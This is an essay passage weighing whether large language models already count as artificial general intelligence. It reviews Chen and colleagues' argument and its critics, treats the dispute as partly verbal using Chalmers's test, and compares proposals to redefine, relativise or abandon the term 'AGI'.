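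Every benchmark needs a scoring rule, so benchmarks of office work tend to leave out the parts of a job that are hardest to score, such as deciding which problem is worth solving. If machines are worse at those parts than at the rest, these benchmarks overstate how much of a job machines can do.

### Slow adoption

Machines might be able to do most work even though employers haven't handed more of it over to them. Nilsson allowed for this when he wrote that programs must be able to do people's jobs, but that it doesn't matter whether anyone has actually automated them. Morris and colleagues take the same view of systems that the law keeps out of use. Employers also need time to change how they work, so adoption could be slow even if machines were very capable.

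Slow adoption is still some evidence that a machine can't do most human work, and it becomes stronger with time. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of adoption remaining low after one year is 70% if the machine can do most work and 95% if it can't. Someone who began at even odds should then put the probability that the machine is capable at 42%, only slightly lower than before. After ten years, the chance of low adoption might be 10% if the machine is capable and still 95% if it isn't. Starting from the same even odds, the probability that it is capable would then be about 10%.

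The reasons for the delay matter more than its length. If a hospital cannot use a machine because the law requires a licensed doctor, the delay is not evidence about what the machine can do. But if a machine is useful only after engineers have rewritten a company's procedures for it, that counts against calling it "highly autonomous". A new employee does not usually need such changes, because she learns the unwritten rules, asks colleagues when she is unsure and remembers the answers.

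Todd disagrees with people who say the intelligence is already there and only needs better software around it. He argues that building that software is a large part of the challenge, and that AGI has not arrived until someone has built it. In early 2026 he thought AI was still worse than almost anyone at managing projects that take more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom. Employers could test newer systems by giving them whole projects of this kind, with the same budget, access and instructions a new employee would get, and recording how often someone has to step in.

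## The argument that general intelligence is already here

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, argue that by reasonable standards the LLMs of the time were already generally intelligent. People count as generally intelligent even though nobody could do most of the jobs that people do for a living, and the authors think it unfair to ask more of a machine. Nature published the article in February 2026. Its authors are the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, and the linguist Leon Bergen (not the Bergen of the Turing test experiments).

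### The five premises

Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Individual people have general intelligence.
2. General intelligence requires enough breadth (abilities in many domains) and enough depth (strong performance within them). It does not require perfection, mastery of every task, a humanlike mind or superhuman ability.
3. People infer general intelligence in one another from behaviour, and the same evidence should count for machines.
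4. Current LLMs behave in ways that people would accept as evidence of general intelligence in a person.
5. General intelligence is the best explanation of that behaviour.
6. Therefore current LLMs have general intelligence.

Chen and colleagues do not say how much breadth and depth is enough, because they think people can recognise clear cases without an exact boundary, such as that a person has general intelligence and a pocket calculator does not. For the fourth premise they use a "cascade" of evidence in three increasingly demanding tiers, which Johnson describes in the University of California's account of the article. The first tier is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is expert performance, which includes gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. They think LLMs have reached both of these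 tiers. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which they think cannot be a requirement because so few people achieve it.

The computer scientists Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had made a similar claim in 2023, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They wrote that models such as ChatGPT were general in the topics they covered, the tasks they performed, the kinds of data they handled and the languages they used. The models could also follow instructions for tasks that nobody had trained them on, such as finding "equiantonyms", pairs of opposites with the same number of letters (like "love" and "hate"). Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared the models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now regarded as the first general-purpose electronic computer, although it was slow and unreliable by later standards.

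They admitted that the models of 2023 made simple arithmetic mistakes and invented court cases. GPT-4, a leading model that year, scored 27 out of 100 on the human profile that Hendrycks and colleagues published later. The comparison with ENIAC makes sense if generality means breadth alone. Chen and colleagues also require depth, so their claim is stronger and easier to test.

### What the standard leaves out

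The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, thinks the important step is the first premise, that people have general intelligence. Chen and colleagues assume this and say Turing would have too. Easwaran isn't convinced. Turing showed that a universal computer can perform any computation another computer can, but it is not clear that he thought intelligence was universal in the same way. If human intelligence is a collection of specialised skills, the first premise is false. The comparison with people would still hold, because Chen states the conclusion conditionally: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

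Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, object to using an individual as the standard because human intelligence is social, embodied and collective. This is a good reason to doubt that a machine as capable as one person has caught up with humanity, but Chen and colleagues claim only that it has caught up with one person.

Their second premise is harder to defend. They start from a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do. When critics object that an LLM has no body, Chen and colleagues reply that this is an anthropocentric bias, because people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio. Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, points out that their own definition is anthropocentric, since the alien might be extremely intelligent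 and still be unable to do many things that people do. Chen and colleagues could avoid the inconsistency by counting only tasks that need no body, but then they would be claiming less than the definition suggests.

They also cite Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. But Hawking had grown up with a working body, so he is no better an example than Helen Keller of a mind formed from text alone.

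The more serious objection is about what a system can learn without acting. AAAI (2025), a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, says that text leaves out everyday knowledge that writers assume everyone shares, and that a system that only watches or reads cannot learn how to act. The report adds that a body is not strictly necessary for learning about causes. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* cites an example from the statistician Gary Smith, who asked LLMs to draw a possum and label five parts of its body. They drew the possum well but placed the labels more or less at random, so that "ear" might point to a foot. Another commenter blamed the way developers had attached image components to language models, and expected developers to fix the problem within one to three years. If the second commenter is right,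 the mistake is weak evidence about what a mind without a body can learn.

Some critics say that general intelligence also requires autonomy. Chen and colleagues agree that LLMs usually act only when a user gives them a task, but they compare an LLM to the Oracle of Delphi, which would be intelligent even if it only answered questions. Will Conner replied on Daily Nous that a general intelligence must be able to form new goals in unfamiliar situations. The oracle comparison does not address his objection, because something could be intelligent without being generally intelligent. GPT-6 Astra's later success on ARC-AGI-3 is a better answer, since players have to work out the goal of each game themselves. Someone still had to start the game, but an employee can show intelligence by finding her own way to finish a project that her manager assigned.

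Children also learn from far less data than LLMs do. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year. That is true, but most people would suspect that the faster learner was more intelligent. By Chollet's definition she would be, other things being equal, so the reply works only for someone who already rejects definitions based on efficient learning.

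Marcus, Quattrociocchi and Capraro accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI. They say the term originally required robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that economic definitions came later. Gubrud's 1997 definition counts against the second claim, because it already referred to replacing people in industrial and military operations. But their point about unfamiliar situations does not depend on the history, because a system that failed whenever a task was new would not be general in any useful sense.

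### The analogy with other people

Chen and colleagues write that people use conversation and problem solving to judge whether others understand, without looking inside their heads. They think people should judge machines the same way.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin answered on Daily Nous that people also know that other people are human. Each person knows what it is like to work something out, and has good reason to think that others do it in a similar way. Maudlin compared this to identifying an apple in a grocery shop, where a quick look is enough unless the shopper knows that many people have been making convincing imitations.

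An example with invented figures shows how much this background matters. Suppose a woman is 99% sure that an adult stranger has general intelligence, but only 10% sure that a new machine does. She talks to each for an hour, and both make sense. Sensible talk might be 50 times as likely from a person with general intelligence as from a person without it. For machines trained on huge amounts of human writing, that ratio might be only three. Her confidence then rises to 99.98% for the stranger, but only to 25% for the machine. The background she shares with the stranger raises her initial estimate and also makes the same conversation stronger evidence.

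The inference can still hold without that background, but it needs stronger evidence. If the machine then does something 40 times as likely with general intelligence as without it, and this evidence is independent of the conversation, her confidence rises from 25% to 93%.

Chen and colleagues say that people credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than LLMs have already provided. This is true, but a person's exam result is only a small part of the evidence about her. Someone who passes a law exam can almost certainly remember what she did yesterday and find her way home. GPT-5 excelled at mathematics but could not store new memories, so researchers have to test a machine for abilities they could take for granted in a person.

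Maudlin goes further, arguing that good output alone can never show that something is intelligent, because a large enough lookup table could produce it. He adds that LLMs prove that an unintelligent system can produce good output without being bigger than the universe. This assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. He would also be more willing to credit a silicon-based alien with intelligence, because it would presumably have evolved somewhat as people did. A similar origin gives reason to expect similar processes, but it matters less as researchers learn to examine a machine's processes directly.

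The philosopher Edward Feser objects that the article confuses what intelligence is with how people detect it. The main argument doesn't require this confusion, since behaviour can be evidence of intelligence without being the definition of it. But Chen and colleagues seem to confuse the two when they answer the objection that LLMs have no model of the world. They say that having one requires "only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed". A lookup table with enough entries could make such predictions too, so this definition doesn't distinguish having a model of the world from giving the answers a model would give.

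Jochen Szangolies disputes what passing Turing's test shows. The test is indeed weak support for the argument, because telling GPT-4.5 to act like a shy young person doubled its success rate.

Salvaggio (2026) argues in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* that all such evidence is suspect because developers build LLMs to produce text that looks like the work of a thinking person. He considers it circular to treat that appearance as evidence of thought. His objection is strongest for conversation, advice and comfort, where a convincing imitation can be hard to distinguish from the real thing. A letter of condolence, for example, can be moving even if its writer understood nothing about grief. The objection is much weaker for work that someone can check, such as code. A program designed only to look correct will usually fail, and Salvaggio himself accepts that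 code either runs or doesn't.

### Whether general intelligence explains the behaviour

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, Vannacci (2026) disputes the fifth premise. He argues that people attribute intelligence to one another because they have no other explanation of human behaviour, whereas everyone knows that LLMs work by using statistics to predict the next token. In a longer Italian version, *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, he says that an LLM's architecture and training objective are enough to explain its behaviour, and that anyone who believes it is intelligent would have to show otherwise.

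No machine could ever meet that condition, because a computer's mechanism fully accounts for whatever it does. People would fail it too if neuroscientists ever explained human behaviour completely. We can also know that a model learned to predict text without knowing what it learned in the process. Similarly, evolution favoured ancestors who had surviving children, but this does not explain how a mathematician proves a theorem. Bergen says of LLMs that "we do not understand why we were successful".

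A more plausible rival explanation is that LLMs have many separate skills, each learned from training on similar tasks. Marcus and his co-authors argue that developers often train models on the benchmarks themselves or on close imitations. They cite a study in which medical models stayed accurate even when the questions lacked key information, but became unreliable after small changes. A model that can answer correctly without key information is probably not diagnosing anything.

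Both explanations predict good scores on familiar tests. Their predictions differ for tasks that nobody prepared the model for, where only a general ability should still help. The equiantonyms were a small example of such a task. Reaching a standard that thousands of students reach every year, such as passing a professional exam, is much less useful for telling the two explanations apart, because developers can collect thousands of old exam papers.

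The breadth also has to belong to a single system. GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test, but other models achieved the later successes in mathematics. A commenter on Leiter Reports asked what the "it" is when people ask whether "it" is intelligent, since nothing in nature separates one version of GPT from the next, or one conversation from another. Researchers can partly answer him by naming a model and a harness and testing the two together. But someone who combines the best results of several models may be describing a system that doesn't exist.

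Expert performance can also depend on knowledge that nobody writes down. The legal philosopher Brian Leiter reports that LLMs decide cases more like law students than like judges. He attributes this to training on published decisions, which omit some of the judges' real reasons. A very intelligent newcomer to the law would have the same trouble, so this is better evidence of limited depth in one profession than of a lack of general intelligence. But the newcomer could learn by working with judges for a few years, and the comparison holds only if an LLM could do the same.

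### What later results changed

Several factual claims on both sides were soon out of date. A commenter with a doctorate in AI wrote on Leiter Reports that LLMs could interpolate between things they had seen but not extrapolate beyond them, and that there was no reason to expect them to produce original proofs. By July, AI models had helped disprove Erdős's conjecture about points one unit apart and the Jacobian conjecture.

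Marcus and his co-authors had dismissed earlier solutions to Erdős problems as recombinations of known techniques, and noted that some of the problems were open only because they were obscure. This was fair at the time. Researchers who reported a batch of AI solutions in early 2026 said themselves that the right expert could easily have solved any of the problems. Nobody could say this of the two conjectures settled later, even if the models partly recombined known ideas, as human mathematicians do. These later results also strengthen the fourth premise, because they bring LLMs close to the top tier of the cascade, at least in mathematics.

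In February, however, the evidence was less clear than the Nature article's subtitle ("The evidence is clear") suggested. When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March, the best models scored below 1%. Learning an unfamiliar game is a good example of the flexibility that Chen and colleagues attribute to LLMs, and the models showed almost none of it on this test. The low scores therefore matter even if, as Chen and colleagues could reply, general intelligence does not require every ability. By September, GPT-6 Astra had mastered the games with a suitable harness, which made the case for general intelligence much stronger than it had been in February.

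Marcus and his co-authors also said that LLMs struggled with long tasks and depended on people to set up, check and correct their work. This claim has held up better, since Astra's scores on tests of practical work suggest that someone still has to check its results.

Their economic evidence is harder to use. They cite economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. That decade has hardly begun, so one year's results can neither confirm nor refute the forecast. They also cite 2023 studies of how much of people's work AI could do, but those studies cannot establish what the models of 2026 can do.

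### Whether sceptics keep retreating

Defenders of the argument often complain that sceptics predict a machine will fail at a task, see it succeed, and then predict it will fail at a slightly harder one. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig suggested in 2023 that people who remain unconvinced by test results may be unwilling to accept any evidence of AGI.

The complaint is fair when a sceptic's theory made the failed prediction. Suppose the theory is that LLMs can only interpolate and that original proofs require extrapolation. An original proof by an LLM would then refute it, and someone who now says that the proof was interpolation has to explain what would count as extrapolation. Another commenter on Leiter Reports, who was unsure that AI had reached human level, had already warned that the distinction was hard to apply, because a network's inputs can vary in so many ways that almost any new input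 lies outside the range of its training data.

The charge of retreating fits Marcus less well. He rejected Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, 2023) and rejected the 2026 claims too, so his verdict has not changed. He and Miles Brundage also set a standard in advance with their list of ten tasks. Vannacci has not retreated either, because his condition rules out every possible success from the start. No result could refute his position, but that also makes it useless for predicting what a model will be able to do.

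People who believe that AGI has arrived can protect their view in a similar way. If a model invents a fact, they can say that people misremember things, and if it cannot learn a game, they can say that nobody can do everything. Each excuse may be reasonable, but together they could excuse almost any set of failures. Chen and colleagues could prevent this by naming in advance which failures would show that a model lacked sufficient breadth.

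### What AI researchers thought

The Decoder reports that 76% of the researchers who answered a survey for the AAAI report thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to AGI. According to Fortune (2025), this result supported Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had said that making LLMs bigger would not be enough for human-level AI.

The survey had 475 participants, but they could choose which topics to answer questions about. Only 31% answered the questions on embodied AI, for example. The 76% may therefore be a share of far fewer than 475 people, and people with strong opinions about AGI may have been more likely to answer.

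The survey also predates the results of 2026, and researchers in the field have often underestimated scaling. According to Stanford HAI's announcement of a talk on a long-running study of AI, the study's latest report examines why insiders failed to foresee how far scaling would go. But besides scaling models up, developers have trained them to reason at length and given them better harnesses, so the 76% could be right about scaling even if Chen and colleagues are right about the resulting systems.

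Experts' forecasts also depend on how AGI is defined. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey that defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th percentile of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do this on at least 90% of each occupation's economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. No individual human could meet this standard. The median expert gave an 80% probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and the median forecast for its arrival was 2050. An expert could therefore accept every premise of the Nature argument and still expect AGI, as the survey defines it, to be decades away.

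## Whether the AGI dispute is about words or facts

An expert who accepts the Nature argument and still expects AGI around 2050 is using the term in two senses, so she is not contradicting herself. How much of the wider dispute these different senses explain depends partly on what kind of term "AGI" is.

### Vague, ambiguous and contested terms

A word is vague if it has borderline cases. "Bald" is vague because nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose before he is bald. A word is ambiguous if it has separate meanings, as "bank" does when it refers to the side of a river or to a place that keeps money.

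*Essentially Contested Concepts* (W. B. Gallie, 1956) describes a third kind of dispute. Gallie imagined a championship in a game like skittles, with no points or referees, in which the champions are whichever team plays best. One team bowls for speed, another for direction, others for height or spin, and each team's supporters call it the champions. The supporters understand one another, but counting skittles could not settle the argument, because they disagree about what makes play good. Gallie thought "art" and "democracy" worked like this. Some people think democracy is mainly the power to remove a government, while others think it is mainly equal access to office or constant participation by citizens.

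He gave seven conditions for an essentially contested concept:

1. It credits someone or something with a valued achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts.
3. People can reasonably rank those parts differently.
4. What counts as the achievement can change with circumstances in ways nobody can predict.
5. Each side knows that others use the word differently, and defends its own use against theirs.
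6. All sides look back to a shared exemplar, such as an admired team or tradition.
7. Their rivalry plausibly helps to sustain or develop what was good about the exemplar.

Gallie added the last two to exclude words that merely confuse two ideas, where people could separate the ideas and stop arguing.

"AGI" is vague, because OpenAI's charter does not say how much work counts as "most". It is also ambiguous, because it can mean either efficient learning or success at paid work. It is harder to say whether the term is essentially contested. It meets the first five conditions for being so fairly well. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) compares intelligence to health and well-being, which also carry judgements about what is desirable. The obvious exemplar is the human mind, but some researchers deny that human intelligence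 is general at all. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* leaves open whether AGI has an exemplar and predicts only that more evidence about what machines can do will not end the disagreement by itself.

### A test for verbal disputes

The philosopher William James described people arguing about a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. They agree about how the man and the squirrel moved, but not about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means passing to the squirrel's north, east, south and west, but not if it means passing its front, side and back.

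David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly from a disagreement about what some word means. His test has three steps:

1. Ban the word.
2. Look for a claim, stated without it, that the two sides still disagree about and that was part of the original dispute.
3. If there is such a claim, the dispute was at least partly about something other than the word. If there is none, it was probably verbal.

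If astronomers discussing Pluto cannot use the word "planet", they may have nothing left to disagree about. Banning the word "murderer" would not end the argument about O. J. Simpson, because people would still disagree about whether he attacked his ex-wife with a knife. For Chalmers, a claim is roughly part of the original dispute if reasonable people who came to agree on whether it was true would then also agree on the original question.

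The test can fail when a language has no other words for the subject. Someone who could not say "good" and had no other moral words might be unable to state a real moral disagreement. Chalmers thinks this happens only with very basic concepts. Consciousness may be one of them, but AGI is not, because people can easily talk about memory, mistakes and jobs instead.

*(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* argues that calling a dispute merely verbal carries a heavy burden of proof when the disputants are philosophers, who usually choose their words with care. The claim needs less proof when the disputants are executives speaking at a product launch.

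### GPT-6 Astra without the word "AGI"

People who disagree about whether Astra is AGI can agree on many facts about it. It scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 62.7% with another. It scored very high in mathematics and much lower on tests of practical work. It learned from far more text than any child reads, and it has no body.

The sentence "Astra is AGI" can start a verbal dispute between one pair of people and a factual dispute between another. Suppose an enthusiast uses the definition in OpenAI's charter and a sceptic uses ARC Prize's. Chalmers suggests giving each meaning its own label, so let AGI₁ be a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, and AGI₂ one that can learn anything people can learn, just as efficiently. If the two agree that Astra is AGI₁ but not AGI₂, they disagree only about the word, not about Astra. If the enthusiast thinks Astra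 could do most jobs unaided and the sceptic thinks it would soon fail at them, they disagree about a fact, whatever they call Astra.

At least four disagreements survive the ban:

| Question about Astra | Evidence that would help settle it |
|---|---|
| If someone corrects it today, will it still act on the correction in three months? | Repeated tests over several months, with whatever notes it normally keeps |
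| How often does someone have to rescue its work? | Counts of interventions, for Astra and for skilled workers on the same jobs |
| Can it decide what is worth doing when nobody can specify the answer? | Ratings by experts who do not know whether a person or a machine chose the project |
| Does it use general methods, or many separate skills that happen to cover the tests? | Tasks unlike its training, and tracing of the steps inside the network |

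Other disagreements disappear once both sides define their terms. Both know that Astra cannot wash dishes without a robot, so they disagree only about whether general intelligence requires dishwashing. They can agree that Astra knows more than any one person and is worse than the best specialists at some jobs, but still disagree about which comparison "human-level" refers to. They also no longer need to argue about whether Astra's real score is 99.9% or 62.7% once each side says which harness it means.

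The question about internal process is partly about what "intelligence" means. On Daily Nous, Tim Maudlin refused to call a machine intelligent based on its output alone, whereas Chen and colleagues infer intelligence from behaviour. If both sides knew every step inside Astra, they might still disagree about whether to call it intelligent, and that disagreement would be about the word. For now they don't know those steps, and knowing them would help predict where Astra will fail.

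Sceptics can state much of their case without the term "AGI". *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists planning at several levels of detail, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. It claims that LLMs have made no progress on any of these. Astra's success at unfamiliar games refutes that claim for generalisation, but it would not have refuted a vaguer complaint that LLMs are "not AGI".

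Some verbal disputes are worth having. Chalmers mentions contracts and laws, in which someone's rights may depend on what a word covers. While OpenAI's contract with Microsoft contained an AGI clause, the meaning of "AGI" affected who could use the technology. Words such as "torture" also change how people treat the things they describe, and announcing that a system is AGI might change how investors or regulators treat it.

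### Keeping the term vague

Many useful words are vague. Biologists disagree about whether viruses are alive, but nobody doubts that a rabbit is. Chen and colleagues defend their use of "general intelligence" on the same grounds.

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner thinks vague concepts can be useful but that AGI no longer is. She compares it to a cloud, which people can point to from far away without agreeing where its edge is. In the early 2000s, the term usefully distinguished the goal from programs that could only read postcodes or filter spam. By 2026 the best systems were inside the cloud, meeting some definitions and falling well short of others, so the term no longer gave people a clear direction. She recommends naming the milestone that matters, such as AI that can do all AI research or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips.

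Toner's argument is persuasive for Astra, which is a borderline case of "AGI", roughly as a virus is of "life". People can use a vague term to classify the easy cases, but nobody was arguing about those. They can also still use it as the name of a field or a rough direction for research.

### Fixing the definition first

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, from June 2026, proposes that institutions examine a definition before they judge any claim that uses it. Its author, J. E. Aguilera Briones, scores definitions on five criteria and then asks who wrote each one, who gains from it, who certifies the result and who may revise it.

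He tried this on an invented claim, that the systems of the time were AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. That performance was enough to count as AGI only under definitions based on task performance, and not under those based on a classification of capabilities, a psychological profile or efficient learning. Under the economic definitions, the claim could not be judged without evidence that machines were replacing workers, and a sixth position did not allow a yes-or-no answer. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so other people might get different results.

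Fixing a definition makes it possible to test whether a machine meets it. Aguilera Briones cites a best score of 24% on ARC's private puzzles in the 2025 competition, and a year later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. Anyone who had settled on efficient learning as the standard had to take that seriously. His questions about who benefits are also useful, because they are mostly missing from the other proposals. But the procedure doesn't determine which definition to use, and an honest institution could adopt a bad one.

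Redefining a word also creates a practical problem. *The Easiest Way to Achieve Artificial General Intelligence*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that people go on understanding the word in its old sense. If scientists defined sentience as recognising oneself in a mirror and announced a sentient robot, the public would still take "sentient" in its ordinary sense. A company that meets a narrow definition of AGI can benefit from the same misunderstanding.

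### Making AGI relative to a set of tasks

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "this system is AGI" is an incomplete statement, like "this town is to the left". A complete one names a family of tasks, how often each task comes up (the distribution μ), a way of scoring performance (Π) and a budget of time, computing power and tools (B). The generality of an agent A is then its average score:

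G(A) = the average of Π(τ, A; B) over tasks τ drawn from μ

Suppose a system scores 0.95 on short office tasks and 0.30 on month-long projects. Its average is 0.885 if 90% of the tasks are short, but 0.625 if only half are. If the pass mark is 0.8, the system passes only with the first mix. Majumdar concludes that claims of AGI that don't specify the mix of tasks and the pass mark are undefined rather than false.

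He also proves that very small changes to the distribution can destroy the property, because they can lead to "cliff sets", groups of tasks on which performance collapses. How much this matters depends on what counts as a small change. Replacing 1% of the tasks with impossible ones lowers the average by at most 0.01, enough to fail only a system that had barely passed. Changing every task slightly could lower it much more, as adding one irrelevant clause did in the GSM-Symbolic experiments.

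He also shows that an agent with finite resources can transfer its skills to other families of tasks only to a limited extent. His last result uses a theorem about computer programs to show that no procedure can correctly certify, for every possible agent, whether it is AGI, and that an agent cannot reliably certify itself either. Testers can still estimate Astra's average score from a sample of tasks, just as programmers can often tell whether a particular program will ever print "hello", even though no procedure can decide this for every program.

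Majumdar's scheme handles the dispute over harnesses better than the other proposals do, because the memory and tools a system may use are part of the statement. But it leaves open which mixture of tasks to care about. Two people who want different things from a machine will choose different mixtures, and the formula gives no grounds for calling either choice wrong.

### Replacing the term

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder, Yann LeCun and a colleague propose replacing AGI as a goal with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). They define SAI as intelligence that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans can do, and can also fill gaps where humans are incapable.

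Goldfeder and colleagues argue that people are specialists who cannot see the limits of their own abilities. In their view, Magnus Carlsen seems brilliant at chess only because other people are so bad at it, and an ordinary computer can beat him. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk have replied that the brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This dispute seems to be largely about words, since both sides can accept that brains are adaptable and limited.

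Goldfeder and colleagues require a definition to be feasible, consistent and possible to assess. They reject OpenAI's definition because testers would have to keep up with an ever-growing set of tasks. The phrase "anything important" has the same defect. They say SAI can be measured clearly by how fast a system adapts to new tasks. But a system may adapt quickly to games and slowly to nursing, so someone still has to choose the tasks. SAI does move attention from what a system can already do to how fast it learns, as Chollet's definition had.

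New names can also become ambiguous. Kriuk's *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) uses a very similar phrase for systems that perform well without settings that people have to tune.

### Dropping it as a research goal

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to stop treating AGI as the goal of the field, and do not try to decide whether any system is AGI. They argue that the shared word gives a false impression of agreement, hides value judgements and lets researchers postpone deciding what a system is for. It also leads to worse experiments, because almost any result can look like progress towards an unspecified goal. They recommend many specific goals, chosen with help from other disciplines and the people the technology affects.

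They admit they cannot rule out the reply that better definitions would solve these problems. Their main answer is that people want AGI as a goal because it offers the field a single vision, and a single vision conflicts with having many specific aims. They add that the word is now so loaded with hopes and fears that a careful definition would not stop the hype.

The advice about specific goals is good, and it covers what researchers should work on, which the other proposals mostly don't. If the field must have one overarching goal, though, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. That goal is at least as vague as AGI, and people disagree about it even more. Dropping the term "AGI" would not answer the four remaining questions about Astra either, although it might encourage more people to study them.

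### The complaint about moving goalposts

Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports that a friend of the writer thinks most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike. It cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who argued that people protect their sense of being special by downgrading each ability that machines acquire. People treated chess skill as a sign of thinking until Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and then gave it less weight.

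Sometimes a success does show that a test was a poor proxy for intelligence. Deep Blue showed that a machine can win at chess without any wider ability, and this reason for rejecting the test applies to any machine that wins in the same way. The case is clearer still if the objection came before the success. Block and French published their criticisms of the Turing test decades before GPT-4.5 passed a version of it, so someone who repeats them now is not changing the standard in response to the result.

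Refusing to accept any test is different. Vannacci in effect does this by setting a condition that no machine could meet. Maudlin is less extreme, because he could say which findings about Astra's internal steps would change his mind.

Enthusiasts can also move the goalposts, by choosing a definition of AGI after they have seen the scores. The tiers of evidence that Johnson describes would be a weak safeguard, because when Chen and colleagues published the tiers, they already believed that LLMs had reached two of the three, and they did not require the third.

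Both sides could check their claims by agreeing on thresholds in advance. For example, they might give a named system and a group of newly hired workers the same 50 two-month projects, with the same instructions and budget. The enthusiast would agree to withdraw her claim about this kind of work if the machine needed human rescue more than twice as often as the workers did. The sceptic would agree to accept the claim if the machine needed rescue no more often than the workers did. A result in between would leave the question open. They should keep the projects private because publicity encourages developers to train for a test, one reason Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are wary of ARC.

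Agreeing on a test in advance does not guarantee that it is a good one. If the machine passed because the projects had leaked, the sceptic could fairly ask for new projects with the same pass mark. If she wanted a higher pass mark or a different kind of work, she would have to explain what the first test had missed and whether a human worker who passed it would have to meet the new standard too.
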